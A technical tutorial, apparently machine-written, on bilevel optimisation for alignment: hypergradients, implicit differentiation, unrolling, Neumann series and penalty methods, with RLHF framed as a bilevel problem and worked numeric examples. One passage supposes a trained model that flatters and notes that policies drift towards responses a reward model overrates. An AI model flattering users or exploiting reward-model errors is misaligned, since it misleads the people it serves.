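# Bilevel optimisation for alignment objectives: inner and outer problems, how they are solved, and when they are tractable

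## What is a bilevel problem, and why describe alignment as one?

A bilevel optimisation problem has another optimisation problem among its constraints. One party chooses the value of one variable, an optimisation process sets the value of another in response, and how good the first choice was depends on that response. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) gives the example of a government that wants farmers to use less fertiliser, because overuse pollutes land and water. The government offers a payment to farmers who stay within a certain range, and the farmers choose how much to use based on what is most profitable for them. To set the payment sensibly, the government has to anticipate their choice.

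AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, has much the same structure. Developers care about how a trained model behaves, but they influence this indirectly, by choosing the rewards and data that training turns into behaviour.

### The general form

Write $x$ for the variable that somebody sets directly and $y$ for the variable that responds. A bilevel problem is then

$$\min_{x}\; f(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y\in\arg\min_{y'}\, g(x,y').$$

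The *inner problem*, often called the lower level, is to minimise $g$ over $y$ with $x$ fixed. Its solution, the *inner solution* $y^*(x)$, generally changes with $x$. The *outer problem*, or upper level, is to minimise $f$ over $x$ with $y = y^*(x)$. Both levels can have further constraints, which the formula omits.

If the inner solution is unique, the bilevel problem reduces to minimising a single function of $x$, namely $\phi(x)=f(x,y^*(x))$. But there is usually no formula for $y^*(x)$, so evaluating $\phi$ at a single point means running the inner optimisation to the end. When the inner problem is training a neural network, each evaluation requires a full training run.

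Bilevel optimisation takes its vocabulary from games in which a leader sets $x$ and a follower picks $y$. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, points out that we can instead treat the whole problem as the leader's alone, with the inner problem as the leader's model of how the world will react. This reading suits machine learning better because a training run is not an opponent.

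### A small example

Take one number on each level:

$$g(x,y)=\tfrac12(y-1)^2+\tfrac12xy^2,\qquad f(x,y)=\tfrac12\left(y-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

The variable $y$ can be read as the only parameter of a tiny model. The training data pull it towards 1, and the term $\tfrac12xy^2$ penalises large values of $y$, with weight $x\ge 0$. Held-out data, which are not used in training, indicate that 0.5 is the right value. This is a simplified version of ridge regression with a tunable penalty, which *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, 2018) uses as a specific case of the bilevel form.

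Setting the derivative of $g$ with respect to $y$ to zero gives $(y-1)+xy=0$, so

$$y^*(x)=\frac{1}{1+x}.$$

The curvature of $g$ in $y$ is $1+x$, which is positive for every $x\ge0$, so this is the only minimum. Substituting it into $f$ gives $\phi(x)=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{1}{1+x}-\tfrac12\right)^2$. With no penalty ($x=0$), the model trains to $y=1$ and $\phi$ is 0.125. With $x=3$, the penalty is too heavy, so the model trains to $y=0.25$ and $\phi$ is about 0.031. With $x=1$, the model trains to $y=0.5$ and $\phi$ is zero, so the best $x$ is 1.

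Minimising $f+g$ over both variables together does not solve the bilevel problem, because it treats $y$ as something the designer can set directly. In this example, $x$ appears only in the penalty, which can only add to the sum, so the joint minimum has $x=0$. The parameter $y$ is then 0.75, halfway between the two targets, and the total is 0.0625, compared with 0.25 at the true solution. The designer cannot obtain this pair of values, because a model trained without the penalty goes to $y=1$, where $f$ takes the worst value that any $x\ge0$ can produce.

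Minimising over $x$ and $y$ in turn does no better. Training with $x=0$ gives $y=1$. With $y$ held at 1, no $x$ lowers $f$, because $x$ does not occur in $f$, so $x$ stays at 0. Franceschi and colleagues observe that this is the normal situation in hyperparameter tuning (the choice of training settings such as penalty weights), where the outer objective does not depend explicitly on the hyperparameters. They affect it only through the trained model. Improving $x$ by gradient descent therefore requires the *hypergradient*, the derivative of $\phi$, which also accounts for how $y^*$ changes with $x$.

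### From Stackelberg to mathematical programming

The oldest idea in bilevel optimisation is the difference between responding to another party's decision and anticipating it. In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed two firms that make the same good, where each firm's output lowers the price for both. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg changed one assumption so that the larger firm knows how the smaller one will react and chooses its own output accordingly.

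Salas makes the comparison in symbols, but it is quicker to see with numbers. Suppose two firms produce $q_1$ and $q_2$ units, and each unit earns a margin of $12-q_1-q_2$ over its cost. The second firm's most profitable reply to $q_1$ is $(12-q_1)/2$, and the first firm's reply to $q_2$ has the same form. If both keep replying to each other, they settle at 4 units each and earn 16 each, which is Cournot's equilibrium. Stackelberg's leader instead substitutes the follower's reply into its own profit formula, which becomes $(6-q_1/2)\,q_1$, and maximises it by producing 6 units. The follower responds with 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9.

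If the follower's output stayed at 3, the leader would earn more by cutting its own from 6 to 4.5. It stays at 6 because the follower would respond to a cut by producing more. The leader's choice is therefore not a best reply to the follower's actual output, so no procedure in which the two sides take turns making best replies will stop there.

The idea entered mathematical programming in the 1970s. Bracken and McGill (1973), in *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints*, described optimisation problems whose constraints contain other optimisation problems. These inner problems could be linear programs, nonlinear programs or two-sided problems, including some games. Much of the theory concerned the conditions that make the whole problem a convex program, in which any local minimum is also a global one. Military planning was an early use, and *Defense Applications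 of Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints* followed in the same journal a year later. *Introduction to Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints (MPECs) and Bilevel Optimization* (2026) also lists production and marketing as early applications, with the inner variables representing the reactions of competitors or opponents.

Min-max problems, which may be familiar from machine learning, are the special case where $g=-f$, so the inner problem maximises the function that the outer problem minimises. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) describes this case as much simpler to deal with than the general one. When the two objectives are unrelated, *Lower Bounds and Accelerated Algorithms for Bilevel Optimization* (2021) notes that exchanging the roles of $x$ and $y$ generally gives a problem with a different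 answer.

### When the inner problem has several solutions

So far $y^*(x)$ has been a single point. If several values of $y$ minimise $g$ equally well, the formulation is incomplete, because $f$ may differ from one of them to the next. Let $S(x)$ be the set of inner solutions. Two conventions fill the gap:

$$\phi_{\text{opt}}(x)=\min_{y\in S(x)}f(x,y),\qquad \phi_{\text{pess}}(x)=\max_{y\in S(x)}f(x,y).$$

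When the inner problem has several solutions, the *optimistic* convention selects the one that is best for the outer objective, and the *pessimistic* convention selects the worst. Suppose training rewards candid and flattering answers equally, and both above everything else, but candid answers are better for the outer objective. The optimistic convention evaluates this reward using the model that gives candid answers, while the pessimistic convention uses the model that flatters.

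Salas gives an example in which the choice between the optimistic and pessimistic conventions decides whether a solution exists. The outer objective is $|x|+y$, and the inner problem minimises $-xy$ over $y$ between 0 and 1. The inner solution is $y=0$ for negative $x$ and $y=1$ for positive $x$, and at $x=0$ every $y$ in the interval is equally good. Under the optimistic convention, the best $x$ is 0, with value 0. Under the pessimistic convention, $x=0$ has value 1, while any negative $x$ has value $|x|$, which can get arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it, so no best $x$ exists.

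The pessimistic problem is also harder to compute. Pujara and Sinha explain that, if the inner problem is convex and regular enough, one can rewrite the optimistic version as a single-level problem, whereas the pessimistic version has no such direct conversion and effectively becomes a three-level problem. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2025) adopts the optimistic convention for simplicity. However, Franceschi and colleagues point out that an actual optimiser converges to some minimiser of the inner objective, not necessarily the one the outer objective favours.

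### Learning from human feedback

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the alignment method that researchers most often write as a bilevel problem. It trains a model on rewards that come from people's comparisons of its outputs.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt $s$, the action is a complete response $a$, and the policy is $\pi_y(a\mid s)$, where $y$ denotes the model's parameters. A *reward model* $r_x(s,a)$ is a learned function, with parameters $x$, that scores a response $a$ to a prompt $s$.

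People are poor at assigning consistent scores but can usually tell which of two responses they prefer, so developers collect comparisons. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model from 1952, connects these comparisons to scores:

$$P(a_1\text{ preferred to }a_2\mid s)=\frac{e^{\,r_x(s,a_1)}}{e^{\,r_x(s,a_1)}+e^{\,r_x(s,a_2)}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one. If one response leads by one point, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. We fit the reward model by choosing $x$ to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the reward.

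The policy then trains to earn a high score without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{y}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_x(s,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_y(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\pi_y(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ over responses from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. In practice, developers subtract this *KL penalty* from the reward, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes. A response that the trained policy gives ten times as often as the reference policy did has its reward reduced by about $2.3\beta$. Developers use the penalty because the reward model only approximates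 human judgement, and a strongly optimised policy tends towards responses that the reward model overrates.

The classic RLHF recipe arranges these parts in three stages. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example responses, fit a reward model to comparisons, and train the policy against that reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT adopted, used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. RLHF is now part of a longer process that includes other methods, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and Lambert reports that leading models go through many rounds of training.

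A single round of RLHF is two ordinary optimisations in a row rather than a bilevel problem, because the reward model is fitted to a fixed set of comparisons and the later policy doesn't affect it. This no longer holds when developers collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, refit the reward model and train again, because a change in the reward then changes the policy, which changes the data the next reward model learns from.

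### Why alignment fits the form

In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) presented what they believed to be the first bilevel formulation of RLHF. Their motivating example is a self-driving car rewarded for arriving as quickly as possible. Training can fully optimise that reward and still produce a car that speeds into accidents. People judge the result by a different objective from the one training optimises, and they can influence the driving only by changing the reward and training again. In bilevel terms, the reward parameters are $x$, the policy parameters are $y$, training on the reward is the inner problem, and the designer's evaluation of the trained policy is $f$.

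*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a toy example of this indirect control. An agent on a ten-by-ten grid earns more reward the closer it is to a goal square, so it learns to walk there by a short route. The outer objective favours policies that tend to move down and to the right, and a goal near the centre. The designer cannot specify the moves and can only choose where to put the goal. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) describes a more practical arrangement, in which the designer keeps the original task reward, adds an adjustable correction, and chooses the correction by how well the resulting policy performs on the designer's own measure.

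Other parts of machine learning used bilevel problems before alignment researchers did. *Meta-learning* trains on many small tasks to find something they share, such as a way of representing images, that lets a model learn a new task from a few examples. In data weighting, the outer variable is a weight for each training example. Zhang and colleagues use a version with a budget, in which a weight of zero drops the example and the aim is to find a small subset that still trains a good model.

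| Problem | Outer variable $x$ | Inner variable $y$ | Outer objective $f$ | Inner objective $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Training settings, such as penalty weights | Model parameters | Error on held-out data | Training error plus penalty |
| Meta-learning | Parameters shared across tasks | Parameters of each task's own model | Held-out error, summed over tasks | Training error, summed over tasks |
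| Reward learning | Reward model parameters | Policy parameters | Misfit to human comparisons of the policy's behaviour, or another measure of that behaviour | Negative of expected reward, often with a KL penalty |
| Data weighting | Weight of each training example | Model parameters | Error on held-out data | Weighted training error |

In three of the four rows, the outer objective uses held-out data. For hyperparameter tuning, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that without this separation, the outer level could simply pick settings that overfit the training data. The small example shows this too, since the best penalty weight drops from 1 to 0 when the training target of 1 replaces the held-out target of 0.5. Reward learning has no such ready-made check. Its outer objective has to come from people's judgements of behaviour, which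 are expensive and sometimes wrong, and the formalism takes $f$ as given. The same taxonomy also cautions that because training a neural network is a nonconvex problem, the usual ways of computing hypergradients may not lead to a solution of the bilevel problem as written.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about how to order the levels. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, make the policy the outer variable and the reward model the inner one, because in repeated RLHF the reward model adapts to the data the policy generates. Both orderings describe the same training loop, but they are different optimisation problems. When the reward is the outer variable, the designer looks for a reward that leads to good behaviour once a policy has trained on it. When the policy is the outer variable, the goal is to find one that still scores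 well after developers have refitted the reward model to its outputs.

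## How is the outer objective differentiated through the inner solution?

The most direct way to estimate a hypergradient is to change each outer variable slightly in turn, retrain, and measure the change in $f$. With $m$ outer variables this takes $m+1$ training runs, which is infeasible when $x$ contains a reward model's millions of parameters. Two methods instead compute all $m$ derivatives from a single training run plus some extra computation. *Implicit differentiation* uses only the end point of training, while *unrolling* differentiates through the steps that led there.

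### Deriving the hypergradient

Suppose that $x$ has $m$ components, $y$ has $n$, and each $x$ has one inner solution. Changing $x$ affects $\phi(x)=f(x,y^*(x))$ directly, because $f$ may contain $x$, and indirectly, because the trained parameters move. The chain rule adds the two effects:

$$\nabla\phi(x)=\nabla_x f+\left(\frac{dy^*}{dx}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_y f.$$

All derivatives are evaluated at $(x,y^*(x))$. Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization*, call the two terms the explicit and the implicit gradient. The explicit gradient is easy to compute. The implicit gradient is harder because it contains $dy^*/dx$, the $n\times m$ matrix of how each trained parameter responds to each outer variable, and there is usually no formula for $y^*$ to differentiate.

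There is, however, an equation that $y^*$ satisfies. The gradient of $g$ in $y$ is zero at an inner minimum, and it stays zero as $x$ varies, because $y^*$ moves along with $x$:

$$\nabla_y g(x,y^*(x))=0\quad\text{for every }x.$$

The left side never changes, so its total derivative in $x$ is zero too:

$$\nabla^2_{yx}g+\nabla^2_{yy}g\,\frac{dy^*}{dx}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dy^*}{dx}=-\big[\nabla^2_{yy}g\big]^{-1}\nabla^2_{yx}g.$$

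Putting this into the chain rule gives the hypergradient:

$$\nabla\phi(x)=\nabla_x f-\nabla^2_{xy}g\,\big[\nabla^2_{yy}g\big]^{-1}\nabla_y f.$$

The implicit function theorem justifies this differentiation, but requires $g$ to be twice continuously differentiable and its *Hessian* $H=\nabla^2_{yy}g$, the matrix of second derivatives in $y$, to be invertible at the solution. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, point out that these conditions imply that $g$ is strongly convex near the solution. Networks with more parameters than training examples typically have flat directions, which make $H$ singular and leave $dy^*/dx$ without a unique value.

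The second term is easiest to understand from right to left. The vector $\nabla_y f$ gives the rate at which the outer objective changes with each model parameter. The inverse Hessian converts a change in the inner gradient into a shift in the inner minimum, and this shift is larger where $g$ curves less. The mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{xy}g$ measures how much the inner gradient changes when each outer variable changes. The minus sign is there because training moves against the inner gradient.

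In the small example from earlier, the inner gradient is $(y-1)+xy$, and the direct gradient is zero because $f$ doesn't contain $x$. The other factors are

$$\nabla_y f=y-\tfrac12,\qquad H=1+x,\qquad \nabla^2_{xy}g=y.$$

At $x=0$ the model trains to $y=1$, so these equal 0.5, 1 and 1, and the hypergradient is $0-1\times1\times0.5=-0.5$. It is negative, so a larger penalty would lower $\phi$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 0.01 lowers $\phi$ from 0.125 to about 0.1201, a drop of 0.0049, close to the 0.005 that the hypergradient predicts. At $x=1$ the model trains to $y=0.5$, which makes $\nabla_y f$ zero. The hypergradient is then also zero, as it should be at the best $x$.

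### Computing it without the inverse Hessian

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so a model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with $(8\times10^9)^2=6.4\times10^{19}$ entries. At two bytes each, they would fill 128 million terabytes, while the model's gradient fills 16 gigabytes. Inverting the Hessian exactly would take on the order of $n^3$ operations for $n$ parameters, as Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud note in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019).

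The formula doesn't need the matrix, though. It needs only the vector $v=H^{-1}\nabla_y f$, which is the solution of the linear system

$$Hv=\nabla_y f.$$

The hypergradient is then $\nabla_x f-\nabla^2_{xy}g\,v$. Computing $v$ requires solving one linear system, whereas computing $dy^*/dx$ first would require solving one for every outer variable.

Iterative solvers can find $v$ using nothing but products of $H$ with vectors. To get such a product for a fixed vector $u$, take the inner gradient, form its dot product with $u$, and differentiate the resulting number with respect to $y$:

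$$\nabla_y\big(\nabla_y g\cdot u\big)=Hu.$$

*Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) credits this method to a 1994 paper by Barak Pearlmutter. The method is exact and never builds $H$, and Liao and colleagues put its computational complexity in the same class as a gradient's. *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) shows that differentiating the same dot product with respect to $x$ gives the product with the mixed derivative. In the small example, the dot product is $\big((y-1)+xy\big)u$. Its derivative in $y$ is $(1+x)u$ and its derivative in $x$ is $yu$, which are the Hessian and the mixed derivative above, each multiplied by $u$.

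*Conjugate gradients* is the classic method for solving $Hv=b$. It minimises the quadratic $\tfrac12v^\top Hv-b^\top v$, whose gradient, $Hv-b$, is zero at the solution. Each step needs one Hessian-vector product and moves in a new direction that does not undo the progress of earlier steps. The method relies on $H$ having no negative curvature. Neural network losses often have negative curvature away from a minimum, so implementations commonly add a small multiple of the identity to $H$, which is called damping.

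The *Neumann series* is the matrix version of the geometric series $1/(1-r)=1+r+r^2+\dots$, with $I-\alpha H$ in the place of $r$:

$$H^{-1}=\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I-\alpha H)^j\;\approx\;\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(I-\alpha H)^j.$$

We apply the truncated sum to $b$ by starting with $u=b$, repeatedly replacing $u$ with $u-\alpha Hu$, adding up every $u$, including the first, and multiplying the total by $\alpha$. *BiMuon* (2026) still uses this recursion, with a fresh batch of training data for each product $Hu$. The series converges only if $\alpha$ is small enough for the direction in which $g$ curves most sharply, and choosing $\alpha$ takes careful tuning, according to *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023).

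Both solvers slow down when $H$ is *ill-conditioned*, meaning that the ratio $\kappa$ of its largest to its smallest curvature is large. *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues, 2020) compares the solvers' guaranteed rates. With the best step size, each Neumann term multiplies the error by at most $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$. The corresponding factor for conjugate gradients is $(\sqrt\kappa-1)/(\sqrt\kappa+1)$. With $\kappa=100$ these factors are 0.98 and 0.82, so reducing the error by a further factor of a thousand takes about 345 Neumann terms or 35 conjugate gradient steps.

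Truncating the Neumann series underestimates the inner solution's response, most severely in directions of low curvature. For example, if two directions have curvatures 1 and 0.01, their inverse curvatures are 1 and 100. With $\alpha=1$, ten terms give exactly 1 in the first direction but only 9.6 in the second, missing about nine tenths of the response there. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) describes this as hidden damping, because $K$ terms behave roughly like the inverse of $H+\epsilon I$ with $\epsilon=1/(\alpha K)$. The estimate will therefore understate the effect of an outer variable that acts mainly through low-curvature directions.

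How much this hurts performance in practice is less clear. Lorraine and colleagues tuned a network with 6,659 parameters that alters training images, so that an image classifier would do better on held-out data. Test accuracy was 92.6% without tuning and 94.6% with three Neumann terms. Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature, gave 94.1%, or three quarters of the gain. Conjugate gradients was unstable and did no better than the identity, despite its better guarantees. On a small linear model, where they could compute the true hypergradient, the conjugate gradients estimate was always closer to it in distance, but given enough outer steps the Neumann estimate was more accurate in direction.

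Liao and colleagues argue that curvature is worth keeping but should not be obtained through repeated Hessian-vector products. They use KFAC, an approximation that ignores interactions between layers and represents each layer's curvature with two small matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature block would have $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries, while the two small matrices have 34 million in total. Inverting the small matrices gives an approximate inverse of the whole block. In their experiments, KFAC offered a better trade-off between speed and accuracy than conjugate gradients or the Neumann series, but the largest models tested were the size of BERT (a 2018 language model with a few hundred million parameters at most), which is still far from 8 billion parameters.

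An algorithm can also save work by keeping running estimates of $y^*$ and $v$ and improving each a little every time it updates $x$, instead of solving the linear system afresh. *BROS* (2026) builds on this scheme. For large models, even these few extra vectors strain memory, so *BROS* does the inner computation in random low-dimensional subspaces.

None of these solvers corrects an error in the inner solution. The derivation assumed that the inner gradient is zero, but real training stops before that point. In one test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled images, *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) reports that neither the inner loss nor the gradient had settled after 100 steps. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes the error from unfinished training from the error in solving the linear system. It also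 describes a 2016 method by Fabian Pedregosa that reduces both errors as the outer optimisation proceeds, which he proved converges when the inner objective is strongly convex. A rough hypergradient is good enough early on, when $x$ is far from its best value.

### Differentiating through the training steps

Unrolling doesn't assume that training has finished. It treats the trained model as the output of a long but ordinary computation, in which each of $T$ updates depends on $x$. With gradient descent and step size $\alpha$, an update is

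$$y_t=y_{t-1}-\alpha\nabla_y g(x,y_{t-1}).$$

Let $Z_t=dy_t/dx$. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, give a recursion for this matrix that holds for any differentiable optimiser. For gradient descent it reads

$$Z_t=(I-\alpha H_{t-1})\,Z_{t-1}-\alpha\nabla^2_{yx}g_{t-1},\qquad Z_0=0,$$

where the subscripts on $H$ and $g$ mean that the derivatives are at $y_{t-1}$. The first term carries forward the effect that $x$ had on earlier steps, and the second adds its effect on the current one. The estimate is then $\nabla_x f+Z_T^\top\nabla_y f$ at $y_T$. This is the exact gradient of the outer objective after $T$ steps of training, and it approaches the hypergradient if $y_T$ and $Z_T$ approach $y^*$ and $dy^*/dx$.

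In the small example at $x=0$, with step size 0.5 and starting from $y=0$, the updates are $y_t=0.5\,y_{t-1}+0.5$ and $Z_t=0.5\,Z_{t-1}-0.5\,y_{t-1}$. The last column of the table gives the value of the implicit formula with the unconverged $y_t$ in place of $y^*$. The true hypergradient is −0.5.

| Steps $t$ | $y_t$ | $Z_t$ | Unrolled estimate | Implicit formula at $y_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
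| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.0625 | −0.1875 |
| 3 | 0.875 | −0.5 | −0.1875 | −0.3281 |
| 5 | 0.9688 | −0.8125 | −0.3809 | −0.4541 |
| 10 | 0.9990 | −0.9893 | −0.4937 | −0.4985 |

A designer who trained for a single step would conclude that the penalty makes no difference, because the penalty's gradient is zero at the starting point $y=0$, which makes $Z_1$ zero. By coincidence, $f$ is also flat at $y_1$.

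The derivative $Z_t$ converges more slowly than the parameter $y_t$. After $t$ steps, $y_t$ is $2^{-t}$ from its limit, while the error in $Z_t$ is $(t+1)2^{-t}$, eleven times as large at ten steps. The same extra factor of $t$ appears in the general error bound that Grazzi and colleagues prove for unrolling, but not in their bound for implicit differentiation with as many Neumann terms as training steps. In *One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms*, Bolte, Pauwels and Vaiter (2023) reproduce a more troublesome version called burn-in, in which the derivative's error can grow at first even though the parameters are already converging.

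There are two ways to carry out the calculation. The first, *forward mode*, updates $Z_t$ alongside training. It doesn't need old iterates, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. But $Z_t$ has $n\times m$ entries, which is 8 trillion for 8 billion parameters and 1,000 outer variables, and the work also grows in proportion to $m$. Forward mode therefore suits problems with only a few outer variables, such as a learning rate and a momentum setting. Franceschi and colleagues also point out that it produces a usable gradient at every step, so one can adjust $x$ during training.

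*Reverse mode* is backpropagation applied to the whole training run. It starts from $a_T=\nabla_y f$ at the final parameters and works backwards with

$$a_{t-1}=(I-\alpha H_{t-1})\,a_t,$$

adding $-\alpha\nabla^2_{xy}g_{t-1}\,a_t$ to the hypergradient at each step. Only one vector of length $n$ travels back, however many outer variables there are, and the time is a small multiple of the original training time. The drawback is that the backward pass needs the iterates in reverse order. Storing all of them for 1,000 steps of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, before counting anything the optimiser itself keeps.

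*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* covers several ways to reduce this memory use. *Checkpointing* stores only some iterates and reruns the stretches between them when the backward pass needs them. The best spacing is about $\sqrt T$ steps. For 1,000 steps, that means storing about 32 checkpoints plus one stretch of 32 steps at a time, which takes roughly one terabyte but requires doing the forward training twice. Another method stores nothing and runs the optimiser backwards from its final state. The updates are reversible in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors grow so quickly that the reconstructed starting point may be badly wrong, so the 2015 paper on reversible learning had to add a way of keeping the digits that rounding would lose. The least demanding option is to differentiate through only the last $K$ steps, which makes the estimate biased.

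### Where unrolling and the Neumann series coincide

Truncated unrolling has an exact counterpart among the implicit methods. Suppose that training has reached $y^*$, and that we run $K$ further steps of gradient descent and differentiate through those alone. The inner gradient is zero, so the parameters stay where they are, and $H$ and $\nabla^2_{yx}g$ are the same at every step. The recursion for $Z$ then adds up to

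$$Z_K=-\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(I-\alpha H)^j\,\nabla^2_{yx}g.$$

This is the implicit formula with the inverse Hessian replaced by $K$ terms of its Neumann series. Lorraine and colleagues prove this equivalence and show that the result converges to the exact implicit derivative as $K$ grows, provided the updates are contractive, meaning that each update brings any two starting points closer together.

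In the small example, one, two and three unrolled steps from $y=1$ give −0.25, −0.375 and −0.4375, the same values as the corresponding number of Neumann terms. The earlier run from $y=0$ used the same step size and gave 0, −0.0625 and −0.1875, so the whole difference comes from the starting point. According to Vicol and colleagues, the two methods agree along the entire path when the inner objective is quadratic in $x$ and $y$ together. The small example is quadratic only in $y$, and its mixed derivative changes as $y$ moves, so the run from $y=0$ doesn't match the Neumann terms.

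Truncated unrolling and the Neumann series give the same result at the optimum, so the choice between them depends on memory. Truncated unrolling stores $K$ sets of parameters, while the Neumann series reuses the final set $K$ times. In Lorraine and colleagues' image experiment, test accuracy was 94.7% with three unrolled steps and 94.6% with three Neumann terms.

Bolte and colleagues study the extreme case $K=1$, differentiating only the last update. This is very easy to program, but its error depends on how fast the inner optimiser converges. In the small example, each step halves the distance to the solution, and the one-step estimate of −0.25 is off by half. With Newton's method, which converges much faster, they found that the one-step and implicit estimates for a logistic regression agreed to within $10^{-12}$. The one-step estimate is much less accurate for gradient descent on an ill-conditioned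 problem, because each step removes only a small part of the remaining distance.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Extra work | Extra memory | Main source of bias | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, conjugate gradients | One Hessian-vector product per solver step | A few vectors of length $n$ | Unfinished training or unfinished solve | Inner gradient near zero, positive curvature |
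| Implicit, Neumann series | One Hessian-vector product per term | A few vectors of length $n$ | Unfinished training, neglect of shallow directions | The same, and a small enough $\alpha$ |
| Unrolling, reverse mode | A backward pass through all $T$ steps | $T$ copies of $y$, or about $\sqrt T$ with checkpoints | Too few steps | Differentiable updates |
| Unrolling, forward mode | $m$ derivative updates at every step | An $n\times m$ matrix | Too few steps | Differentiable updates, few outer variables |
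| One-step differentiation | A backward pass through one update | A few vectors of length $n$ | Slow inner convergence | A fast inner optimiser |

Some outer variables, such as the learning rate and the initial parameters, can be tuned by unrolling but not with the implicit formula, because they affect where training is after $T$ steps but not where the minimum is. In the small example, the minimum is at $1/(1+x)$ for any step size.

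When both approaches apply, the evidence favours implicit differentiation on well-behaved inner problems. Grazzi and colleagues compared hypergradient estimates on four kinds of synthetic problem. On average, implicit differentiation with conjugate gradients was the most accurate method and unrolling the least. They then tuned about 100,000 penalty weights for a classifier of newsgroup posts. With 50 inner steps, conjugate gradients reduced the outer objective to 0.64, compared with 0.89 for unrolling. Unrolling also ran out of memory on an 11-gigabyte graphics card between 50 and 100 steps. However, the classifier tuned with conjugate gradients was slightly less accurate on test data, at 63.1% compared with 64.2% for unrolling.

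Grazzi and colleagues also trained equilibrium models, networks whose output is the point at which repeating an update no longer changes the result. Every method worked when they forced that update to be contractive. Without the constraint, the ranking changed: the implicit methods were unstable at all but a few learning rates, and unrolling was more reliable. Contraction isn't guaranteed when training a large neural network, so the methods that use fewer computing resources also rest on the most doubtful assumptions there. Every method in the table needs second derivatives of $g$ in some form, whereas penalty methods need only gradients.

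## How can second derivatives be avoided?

A *penalty method* avoids second derivatives by training two copies of the model, one on $g$ alone and one on $g$ plus a small multiple of $f$. It compares their gradients to estimate how the inner solution responds to $x$.

### Replacing the inner problem with an inequality

Let $g^*(x)=\min_y g(x,y)$ be the *value function*, the lowest inner loss that any $y$ can reach for a given $x$. Saying that $y$ minimises $g$ is the same as saying that $g(x,y)$ is no greater than $g^*(x)$, so the bilevel problem becomes

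$$\min_{x,y}\; f(x,y)\quad\text{such that}\quad g(x,y)\le g^*(x).$$

This is true whether or not $g$ is convex. A penalty method then drops the constraint and charges for violating it, at a price $\lambda>0$:

$$L_\lambda(x,y)=f(x,y)+\lambda\big(g(x,y)-g^*(x)\big).$$

The inner solution is still there, hidden inside $g^*$. What makes the reformulation useful is that the gradient of $g^*$ doesn't involve $dy^*/dx$. By the chain rule,

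$$\nabla g^*(x)=\nabla_x g(x,y^*)+\left(\frac{dy^*}{dx}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_y g(x,y^*)=\nabla_x g(x,y^*),$$

because $\nabla_y g$ is zero at the inner solution. This is a case of Danskin's theorem, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy*, use to avoid the Hessian. In the small example, $g^*(x)=\frac{x}{2(1+x)}$. Its derivative is $\frac{1}{2(1+x)^2}$, which is the same as $\nabla_x g=\tfrac12y^2$ at $y=1/(1+x)$.

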